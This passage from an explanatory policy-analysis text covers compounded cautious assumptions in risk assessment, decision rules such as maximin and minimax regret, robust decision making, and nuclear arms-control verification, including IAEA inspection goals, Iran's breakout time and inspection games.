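Even if an analyst can never be sure she has listed every assumption, one reason to run the test is that it removes the objections it covers. In the bomber example, Plan B lost on its backers' own figures, so they could no longer cite those figures as a reason to choose it. They might still have been right because of something neither side had included in the model, but they would have had to say what it was.

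This works only if the analyst reports which conditions she tested and which she left favourable. Even the Oxford study of AI agreements, which made four pessimistic assumptions, left some other conditions favourable. A reader who knows what an analyst left out can judge whether it matters and can sometimes suggest a fix. In the example with inspectors and satellites, a critic who saw that the treaty fails under strained relations might propose that B redirect its satellites as soon as A restricts access, instead of waiting for relations to turn hostile. The probability of detecting a skilled cheater would then rise from 0.44 to 0.67, and the treaty would pass in all six cases.

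## When can a conclusion fail the test and still be right?

B could repair its treaty by redirecting its satellites sooner, but other plans fail only because the analyst assumed that several unlikely problems would occur at once. Such a failure is weak evidence that the plan would fail under the conditions it is likely to face.

### How cautious assumptions multiply

Suppose B's parliament will spend up to $100 million a year on inspecting A. The annual cost is the product of four numbers: how many sites A has, how often inspectors visit each one, how many hours a visit takes, and what an hour costs. B's median estimates give a cost of $5 million. A careful official replaces each number with its 95th percentile, the value it has only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. If each of these is three times the median, the cost rises by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, to $405 million, and the official reports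 that B cannot afford the treaty.

To see how unlikely that bill is, assume that the four numbers are independent and *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that each logarithm has the same standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above the middle of each curve. Multiplying the numbers adds their logarithms, so the official has raised the logarithm of the bill by 4 × 1.645σ. But the bill's own standard deviation is only 2σ, because high values of one number tend to coincide with ordinary or low values of the others. The official's bill is therefore

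$$\frac{4 \times 1.645\,\sigma}{2\sigma} = 3.29$$

standard deviations above the median. That puts it at about the 99.95th percentile, a 1-in-2,000 case. The bill's true 95th percentile is only $45 million, and it has about one chance in 80 of exceeding parliament's limit.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this effect "creeping safety". Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, examined simple products like this one and five published risk simulations, and found dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others.

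Critics of caution sometimes exaggerate the effect by multiplying the four one-in-twenty chances together to get 1 in 160,000. *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (Finkel, 1989) explains that this figure covers only the cases in which every number exceeds its 95th percentile. The bill could also pass $405 million if one number were far above its 95th percentile and the others were high but below theirs.

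The result also depends on the four numbers being independent. A secretive government might spread its stores over more sites and also keep inspectors waiting at every gate, so two of the numbers would rise together. But if A's extra sites were small, more sites would mean shorter visits. The table gives the odds when every pair of logarithms has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Chance of a bill above $405 million | Chance of a bill above $100 million |
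|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 13 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 8 |

If the adverse conditions are perfectly correlated, assuming them all together does not compound the pessimism, and the official's bill is the 95th percentile. Political conditions often have a common cause, such as a hostile government, so an analyst who combines several bad political assumptions may be exaggerating less than one who combines unrelated technical ones.

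### What happened when regulators did this

For years, American regulators compounded cautious assumptions when they estimated cancer risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, note that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times too high. They say the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumed that factories ran at full capacity and that some people spent their whole lives outdoors at the most polluted spot. The agency also counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones.

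If these habits exaggerated every risk equally, regulators could still rank the risks correctly. Nichols and Zeckhauser worry more about unequal exaggeration. In their example, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards A. A defence ministry that inflated its estimates of one rival more than another could make the same mistake.

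Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, shows how much the assumptions can matter. Its guidelines generally required a clean-up if an exposed person's estimated lifetime risk of cancer was at least 1 in 10,000. For risks between that and 1 in a million, managers could decide whether to clean up. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, examined 141 sites and replaced the EPA's cautious values with averages for just three inputs: chemical concentration, how long people were exposed, and how much they swallowed. The EPA's estimates were 27 times higher than the new ones. More than 40 per cent of the sites that had required a clean-up moved into the discretionary range.

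In a companion paper, *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) looked at 67 sites with data on average concentrations. By the EPA's method, which uses cautious inputs, 94 per cent of them needed a clean-up, but with average inputs only 54 per cent did. So at about four sites in ten, the conclusion "this site can be left alone" failed only because the inputs were cautious. For 86 sites, they also simulated the whole range of possible risks, and at nearly two-thirds of these the EPA's figure fell in the 99th percentile.

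Viscusi and Hamilton calculated that 95 per cent of the clean-up money went on removing only 0.5 per cent of the cancer risk. That figure depends heavily on one site in Sunnyvale, California. Using the EPA's cautious inputs, they expected 731 cancers over thirty years at all the sites combined, 652 of them at Sunnyvale. The figure also depends on counting cancers across the whole population. *The Superfund Debate*, a review of their work in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that this gives little weight to a serious danger when only a few people live near it.

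Finkel accepts that caution can distort priorities, but his more general reply to the critics is that a high estimate may be closer to the average risk than it looks. When uncertainty is very wide, a few terrible possibilities pull the average far above the median. In the inspection bill example, the average is only $12 million. But if each number's 95th percentile were more than about 15 times its median, instead of three times, the average bill would exceed the bill's own 95th percentile, and an official who budgeted for that percentile would set aside too little to cover the average.

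Finkel also shows that some supposedly cautious assumptions are not cautious. Assessors usually estimated the effect of a small dose by drawing a straight line down from the effects of large ones, and most experts thought this was the most pessimistic plausible method. But for vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a line drawn from the high-dose experiments made the chemical look only one-ninth as potent as the low-dose experiments did. Assessments also left out some factors entirely, such as some people being much more susceptible to cancer than others. Exaggerations may have made up for these omissions, so removing only the exaggerations could make the final answer less accurate.

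This is a good reason not to correct estimates piecemeal, but it's a poor defence of the old method, because nobody could tell whether the errors cancelled out for a particular chemical. Nichols and Zeckhauser propose that scientists report a range of estimates with the probability of each, and that policymakers use the weighted average. If a risk has a 90 per cent chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of being 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000. They concede that for some steps, such as extrapolating from animals to people, the probabilities would be experts' subjective judgements.

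### Why reactor engineers added best estimates

Engineers who analysed nuclear accidents also began with pessimistic assumptions throughout. According to the 2009 edition of the IAEA's guide to reactor safety analysis, they had slow computers and little experimental data, and pessimism was a simple way to allow for what they didn't know. As experiments and computer models improved, many countries moved towards realistic calculations with stated uncertainties.

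One reason was that pessimistic inputs can hide a danger. Suppose a small pipe breaks and a reactor starts to lose its cooling water. An engineer who assumes that the core is running at unusually high power seems to be cautious. But higher power makes the water boil harder, so the calculation may show a froth of steam and water rising further up the fuel rods and cooling them. The rods' metal casing could get hotter in reality than in the pessimistic calculation. In another of the IAEA's examples, engineers assume that steam carries away less water. That makes the upper part of the core hotter, but it also leaves more water in the cooling system, so the core seems to refill sooner than it really would.

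Pessimistic assumptions can also hide how large a nuclear plant's safety margin is. Operators may then accept tighter limits than they need or shut the reactor down unnecessarily. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British guide for the nuclear industry, describes excessive conservatism as relatively common and warns that it makes safety cases larger, more complex and more expensive.

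The alternative is *best estimate plus uncertainty*. Engineers use the most realistic model they have, estimate the uncertainty in its inputs and equations, and combine those uncertainties statistically, accounting for correlations between them. They must then show a high probability that the reactor stays within its safety limits. They also vary the inputs to look for a "cliff edge", where a small change makes the plant behave much worse.

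Engineers commonly run the model 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time, and keep the worst result. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the worst result is at least as bad as the true 95th percentile. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so the caution doesn't compound as it did in the inspection bill.

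Engineers still use conservative calculation. The 2009 guide recommends it when a plant has a large margin, because it is simpler and cheaper, and calls for best estimates when the margin is small. The current edition, the IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), lists four approaches ranging from wholly conservative to wholly realistic. In all but the wholly realistic one, including best estimate plus uncertainty, engineers make conservative assumptions about which safety systems will be working.

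It makes sense to assess a treaty in the same order. If the treaty passes a crude pessimistic test, the analyst can stop. If it fails, she has a reason to do the more demanding calculation before telling anyone that the treaty is unworkable.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Reactor engineers can measure how water boils, but B has no comparable experiments for estimating how likely A's government is to cheat. An average based on invented probabilities may be of very little use. The maximin rule avoids this problem because it compares only the options' worst outcomes, regardless of their likelihood.

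The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Suppose you live in New York and must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you should take the bad job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought it irrational to base the choice on such an unlikely outcome.

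The rule can even increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a choice between a chemical with a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and one that is probably harmless but has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The second chemical's average risk is 1 in 20,000, but someone who looks only at the worse possibility will choose the first, which doubles her risk.

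It may also be unclear which option is the cautious one. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule of precaution forbids everything, because every action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, A may cheat if B signs a treaty, but the two countries may have an arms race if B refuses.

The philosopher John Rawls, whom Harsanyi was attacking, had defended maximin more narrowly, for choices with three features: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the rule guarantees, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. The Chicago example lacks the first two features, because airlines' accident rates are well known and the better job matters a good deal.

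Sunstein came to a similar view in *Maximin* (2020). He calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but allows that it may make sense when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and regulators cannot assign probabilities to them. He adds that the case becomes harder if avoiding the catastrophe would cost a great deal or mean giving up very large benefits. Harsanyi would have rejected even this exception, because he thought that people who lack good statistics can always form subjective probabilities and should use them. His approach is consistent, but a minister who followed it might have to risk a war based on a probability that his advisers could not agree on.

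### Choosing the option you would regret least

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also requires no probabilities but depends less on the worst case. *Regret* is the difference between an option's outcome and the outcome of the best option in the same circumstances.

Suppose B can refuse the treaty and build more weapons, sign it with light inspections, or sign it with thorough ones. The table gives B's losses in billions of dollars, including the harm from any cheating, with the regret in brackets.

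| | A is honest | A cheats clumsily | A cheats expertly | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weapons | 50 (48) | 50 (38) | 50 (0) | 50 | 48 |
| Light inspections | 2 (0) | 30 (18) | 90 (40) | 90 | 40 |
| Thorough inspections | 10 (8) | 12 (0) | 55 (5) | 55 | 8 |

An option's regret in each column is its loss minus the smallest loss in that column. If A is honest, for example, light inspections have the smallest loss, 2, so building weapons has a regret of 48. The best option by this measure is the one whose largest regret is smallest.

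Under maximin, B should build weapons, because its worst possible loss is then 50, compared with 55 under the treaty. Under minimax regret, it should sign the treaty with thorough inspections. The treaty fails the worst-case test by 5, but it would reduce B's loss by 40 if A is honest and by 38 if A cheats clumsily. Building weapons would have the lower average loss only if the chance of expert cheating were nearly nine in ten or higher.

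In 1954 another statistician, Herman Chernoff, pointed out a flaw in minimax regret. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose a general suggests bombing A's weapons plants, which would give B a loss of 120 if A is honest, 100 if it is cheating clumsily and 5 if it is cheating expertly. Bombing has a worst regret of 118, so the rule rejects it. But it lowers the best possible loss under expert cheating from 50 to 5, which raises the worst regret of thorough inspections from 8 to 50. Building weapons has a worst regret of 48, so the rule now selects that instead. An analyst who uses the rule therefore has to justify her list of options as well as her figures.

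### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Both rules end with a single recommendation, whereas *robust decision making* is meant mainly to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It resembles the six-case test of inspectors and satellites, but uses a computer to run far more cases than anyone could check by hand.

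The analysts and decision-makers first agree on the possible plans, the uncertain conditions, and what counts as failure. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those conditions. Next, a search program looks for a short description of the combinations in which the plan fails, such as "a skilled cheater and strained relations". A good description covers most of the failures and few of the successes. The analysts use it to improve the plan, run everything again, and show the decision-makers what each improvement would cost. Nobody needs to ask how likely the dangerous conditions are until that point.

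RAND used the method in a study of the Colorado River for the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's big dams. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), by David Groves, Jordan Fischbach and colleagues, tested how the existing way of running the river would perform up to 2060. It combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of reservoir operating rules, making 23,508 futures. One kind of failure was Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level.

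The team's search showed that the lake was vulnerable when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and also averaged less than 13 million over at least one eight-year period. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) The first condition was not extreme, since 15 million was roughly the average over the previous century. So the existing plan could fail without a freak drought, which a single worst-case calculation would not have revealed. The team then tested packages of water-saving measures and new supplies, which made failure less common but did not eliminate it. In the summer of 2022 the lake fell to about 1,040 feet.

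The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on how many futures each source supplied, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail. In the Colorado study, 1,244 of the flow sequences came directly from a reconstruction based on tree rings and 112 came from climate models. Counting every failure equally would have given the reconstruction eleven times as much weight as the climate models, though nobody had judged it eleven times as believable. The description of the dangerous conditions is less sensitive to this problem, because planners can use it to decide what to watch for whichever source turns out to be right.

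Ajay Bhave, Declan Conway and colleagues (2016) reviewed whether developing countries could use the method to adapt to climate change. They thought it promising but listed several obstacles: it needs a lot of data and skilled staff, there were few examples of its use in actual decisions, and it offers limited help with surprises. More computing power can't solve the problem of surprises, because a computer varies only the conditions someone has put into the model.

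## How do inspectors decide which cheater to plan for?

A computer can simulate a treaty under thousands of possible futures only after someone has specified how much the cheater takes, how quickly he works, how well he hides the theft, and whether he changes his plans when the inspectors change theirs. Inspectors cannot plan for every cheater, because they would always miss a small enough theft. They have to choose one, and that choice strongly affects whether the treaty passes the test.

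### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In 1979 Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, defended the SALT II treaty before the Senate with a practical test. He called verification "adequate" if the United States could identify any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls this a more stringent test that puts more emphasis on visits to Soviet sites.

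The new definition was hardly stricter than the old one. The administration applied it to the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defines effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary", which is very close to what Brown had asked for. Verification methods changed more. SALT relied entirely on national technical means, whereas the INF Treaty also let inspectors visit the other side's missile bases (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

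Both definitions leave open how large a violation must be to count as significant, and how long a response takes. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, addressed the size of the violation when he defended the INF Treaty in the Senate. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he admitted that no verification regime could rule out hidden missiles in the Soviet Union. But he argued that a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and would grow less reliable over time because nobody could test-fire the missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, told senators the Soviet Union could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force". Shultz's concession that no verification is absolute fits this argument. These officials were planning for a cheater who needed a large force, so they could accept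 failing to detect one who wanted only a few missiles.

Whether three missiles matter depends on military doctrine. Allan Krass, who wrote SIPRI's 1985 book, connects "adequate" verification with the belief that when both sides have very large arsenals, a few more weapons make no difference. On that view, the United States could take its time to respond. Reagan's officials saw more value in small advantages, so they also worried about smaller violations. Krass preferred the older standard and thought the SALT treaties more than met it. He feared that a government that treated every possible breach as equally serious would overload its monitoring system with ambiguities and suspicions.

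The older standard should become harder to meet as arsenals shrink. Twenty hidden warheads add 1 per cent to an arsenal of 2,000 but double an arsenal of 20. But Krass doubted that deep cuts would require more verification, because he expected governments to make such cuts only if suspicion also fell. A government planning for a hostile opponent could not rely on that favourable political assumption.

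Dewey thought the SALT standard far too lax. He said it rested on five false beliefs: that the mere possibility of detection deters cheating, that cheating would be irrational because the treaty is so important, that secret gains would be insignificant, that being able to observe weapons is much the same as being able to detect cheating, and that a joint US–Soviet commission would deal with complaints. One of his main examples was a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. It went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there.

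The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, so Dewey was right about the violation. The risk of detection had evidently not deterred the Soviets. But American intelligence found the radar before it was finished, and it never went into operation, so the detection came in time by Brown's test. Dewey's opponents could also cite an American general, John Chain, who testified that the Soviets had complied with "the large majority of the treaties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*.

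Dewey's doubts about the commission look stronger in hindsight. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States and Russia had accused each other of violations that the treaty's own commission could not resolve, as Mayhew and colleagues describe. (The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so its collapse is poor evidence about how well they worked.)

He also saw that a ban is easier to check than a limit. Suppose Moscow has 800 missile launchers but accepts an American estimate of 440 and agrees to cut them by half. The West would expect 220 to remain. Dewey calculates that Moscow would still have 400 if it halved its real force, and 580 if it destroyed only the 220 the West expected. Under a complete ban, a single launcher found anywhere proves a violation, so nobody needs an accurate initial count.

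### One bomb's worth of material

The IAEA has to quantify both the size of the violation and the time available. Its *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the cheater has more enrichment left to do, and the significant quantity rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

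In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA also described the cheater as a state that follows a planned sequence of actions, chosen to give it a high chance of making at least one bomb with little risk of discovery before then. The state always tries to conceal what it is doing, for example by falsifying records, replacing stolen fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are visiting. This cheater is bright and knowledgeable, like Kahn and Mann's enemy, but it isn't malevolent, because its goal is to get a bomb rather than to do whatever is worst for the inspectors.

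In 1977, an IAEA advisory group proposed numerical goals for planning inspections. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that these were provisional guidelines, not requirements. He and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high, which would put the correct values at roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

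The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms allows for losses in manufacturing. That figure is therefore reasonable for a state making a simple first bomb. A more skilled designer, or one who will accept a smaller explosion, needs less. If inspectors are planning for either of these cheaters, 8 kilograms is a favourable assumption, even though the phrase "cannot be excluded" makes it sound conservative.

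### How the size of the theft drives the result

The calculation that gave B a 0.68 chance of catching A works for any random inspection. If $r$ of $N$ sites are in violation, and inspectors visit $n$ of the $N$ at random and recognise every violation they see, their chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-r}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $n$ sites, and the numerator is the number of those ways that miss every violation. The table applies the formula to thefts of different sizes from A's hundred canisters, assuming perfect instruments.

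| Canisters emptied | Chance that testing 20 finds a dummy | Tests needed for a 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 20 |

The inspectors, instruments and quota are the same in every row of the middle column. Without any error in arithmetic, an advocate of the treaty can report a detection probability of 0.90 by assuming ten dummies, while an opponent can report 0.20 by assuming one.

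The assumed size matters so much because every extra canister the cheater has to empty gives the inspectors another chance to find a dummy. Each dummy escapes testing with probability $1 - n/N$, so all $r$ of them escape with a probability of about $(1 - n/N)^r$. With a quota of 20, that is 0.8 for one dummy and about 0.8⁵, or 0.33, for five.

Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how many canisters to assume a cheater will take. If each canister holds 1.6 kilograms of plutonium, a cheater needs five to get the IAEA's 8 kilograms, and testing 20 gives B a 0.68 chance of catching him. If Cochran is right that 1 kilogram is enough for a bomb, the cheater needs only one canister, and the chance falls to 0.20. To get back to 0.68, B would have to test 68 canisters, which more than triples the inspectors' work.

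At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, inspectors have to measure liquids and powders rather than count items. Cochran puts the gap between the books and the measurements at about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through. Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year extracts about 800 kilograms of plutonium and cannot account for 4 to 8 of them, up to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran concludes that a state with one of these could divert a bomb's worth in about a month without detection, unless somebody informed on it. Lowering the significant quantity to 1 kilogram would bring the detection goal closer to the amount a bomb requires, but inspectors would be even less able to meet that goal with these measurements.

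### How quickly could the cheater finish?

The IAEA also estimates *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state already has all the workshops it needs, has practised with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The agency used these estimates to derive *timeliness goals*, which determine how often inspectors should check each kind of material.

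| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are conservative. Few states would have everything ready in advance, and the estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. They are still plausible. Cochran calculates from shipping dates that Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

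The timeliness goals are less conservative, because each is at least as long as the upper end of the conversion time. A state that steals plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors return. Cochran found this puzzling. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals required.

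Even prompt detection might not help. An alarm is useful only if

$$\text{time to a bomb} > \text{time to detection} + \text{time to respond}.$$

If making the parts takes ten days, inspectors who notice the theft on the first day leave nine days for a response. Cochran argues that this is too short for diplomatic pressure, or even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its Board of Governors to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. More frequent inspections cannot solve that problem. A government that wants more time has to keep the material scarce or in a form that takes longer to convert.

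Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote these assumptions into its *Safeguards Criteria*, a set of rules on how often and how thoroughly to inspect each kind of plant. The agency made the pessimistic assumption that any state might be able to turn stolen material into a bomb, whatever inspectors knew about that state. But inspectors mostly looked at material in places the state had declared, so the planners were still making a favourable assumption about where a state would cheat. In the 1990s the agency learned that some states had undeclared material at undeclared sites.

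The agency has since moved to a separate plan for each state. Its analysts list the plausible ways that state could get one significant quantity, including through secret plants, and concentrate on the most important ones. They consider the state's technical abilities and its cooperation with inspectors, but they do not judge whether it intends to build a bomb. Where the agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect some plants less often. This saves effort, but a wrong conclusion about a state could weaken the inspections that might have exposed the mistake.

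### Iran's breakout time

*Breakout time* is the time a state would need to make a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, after deciding to break its commitments. It became the main measure of the nuclear deal that Iran signed with six world powers in 2015. American officials said the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and would keep it there for a decade.

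The figure counted only the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal let Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, using 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, and keep a stock containing about 200 kilograms of uranium. Starting from that stock and from natural uranium, Iran would need roughly 4,400 *separative work units*, the standard measure of enrichment effort, to get 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent purity. If each centrifuge supplied 0.85 units a year, the centrifuges would supply 4,300 a year in total, so this would take about a year.

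That calculation is pessimistic because it ignores breakdowns, the work of rearranging the machines, and the months or more that Iran might need to build a working bomb. But it is optimistic in assuming that Iran would use the plants the inspectors were watching. A state that enriched uranium at a secret site could use up much of its breakout time before anyone found out. Critics of the deal also thought that Iran might reinstall stored centrifuges and finish sooner.

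Breakout time also depends heavily on how enriched the stock already is, because most of the effort of enrichment goes into the early stages. After the United States left the deal, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts its stock of this uranium at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. That contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This is why Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025) describes the stock as enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Making the first bomb's worth from about 50 kilograms of it would take about 60 separative work units, which the 5,060 old centrifuges could in theory have done in about five days.

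Nobody outside Iran can do this calculation reliably in late 2026. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They began attacking Iran again in February 2026. Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for about seventeen months.

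The IAEA told its Board in June 2026 that it could not give the stock's size, composition or whereabouts. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because since February 2021 inspectors had been unable to visit the workshops that make them. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not show what was inside. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. In June the agency did not know the plant's exact location, and in November it was "increasingly concerned" that inspectors had still not seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

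Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable, impracticable and inconsistent with its security. This is an unusually severe case of the transparency-security tradeoff, since an air force could also use a report that showed inspectors where the uranium was. The agency replied to such arguments that Iran's obligations remained in force. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the agency's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) describes a further appeal on 19 November by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, who said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. In the previous quarter, the inspectors had inspected only the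 undamaged power station at Bushehr.

The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but it has not found that Iran did so. The uranium may be under rubble. But an analyst who wants to show that Iran is far from a bomb should assume that Iran can reach the uranium and has a small secret enrichment plant. Cochran quotes an estimate that a plant able to make 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year would cover about 500 square metres. Iran could use a far smaller plant if it started with uranium already enriched to 60 per cent.

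### When the cheater reacts to the inspectors

The calculations so far start from an assumed plan for the cheater and show what the inspectors would see, but a real cheater can study the inspectors before choosing a plan. Mathematicians call this situation an *inspection game*, and Melvin Dresher of RAND analysed an early one for arms control in 1962.

Suppose, for example, that B's inspectors visit A's store of plutonium metal on the first of every month and would notice any theft. A can steal the metal on the second and finish the bomb parts in ten days without risking interruption. If B instead makes surprise visits, with a one-in-thirty chance of a visit each day, the average number of visits hardly changes, but A runs a 29 per cent risk that the inspectors arrive during those ten days. B can no longer promise to check every month, though, because more than a third of thirty-day periods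 will pass without a visit. The IAEA does use random inspections at short notice, and when planning it considers whether conditions in a state allow them.

A can also decide not to cheat at all. Let $g$ be what A would gain by cheating successfully, $L$ what it would lose if caught, and $p$ the detection probability. A does better by complying when

$$pL > (1-p)\,g, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{L}{g} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

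If A wants to empty one canister and B tests twenty, $p$ is 0.2, and the loss has to be more than four times the gain to deter A. If A needs five canisters, $p$ is 0.68, and a loss about half as large as the gain is enough. This break-even analysis suggests that even a detection probability of 0.2 may deter a government with a lot to lose, but no probability will deter one that doesn't mind being caught. The IAEA accepted in 2001 that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify and depends partly on how much a state wishes to stay undetected. A state that throws the inspectors out and enriches uranium openly doesn't wish to stay undetected, so the only protection left is the time it needs to enrich the uranium.

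B also has an incentive to avoid the cost of inspecting. Suppose that A loses four times as much if caught cheating as it gains if not caught. Each year B either inspects the whole store, which costs 1, or skips the inspection, and an inspection prevents a loss of 50 if A is cheating. If A never cheats, B will want to skip inspections to save money, and A will then want to cheat. The two sides' choices are stable only when both are unpredictable. B inspects 20 per cent of the time, which leaves A indifferent between cheating and complying, and A cheats 2 per cent of the time, which leaves B indifferent about inspecting. In this model, doubling A's loss lets B cut its inspections to 11 per cent, but A still cheats 2 per cent of the time.

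B can do better by committing in advance to inspect 21 per cent of the time. If A believes this commitment, A will expect to lose by cheating and will comply. But the commitment is hard to keep. After ten years in which the inspectors have found nothing, B's parliament may question the expense, and a patient cheater could wait for it to stop funding inspections.

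## What happened when a worst-case way of hiding nuclear tests entered the test-ban talks?

In 1959, while the United States was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with the Soviet Union and Britain, American scientists described a way to hide tests that the inspectors had not planned for. They calculated that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would shake the ground too weakly for the planned monitoring system to detect. Nobody could rule the method out, although it had never been tried. Governments still argue about it, most recently over a faint tremor in western China.

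### The monitoring system of 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had created strong pressure for a ban. The United States wanted a system of controls before it signed anything, because it feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could test in secret. The Soviet government suspected that inspectors would spy. In July 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out which nuclear tests they could detect.

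They soon agreed about tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because an explosion deep enough to trap its radioactive debris gives itself away only through seismic waves. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the experts had data from just one such nuclear explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, meaning that it released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.)

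The system also had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should move up first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it move down first at some stations. The experts accepted only this method, which works badly for weak signals because background noise hides the first movement.

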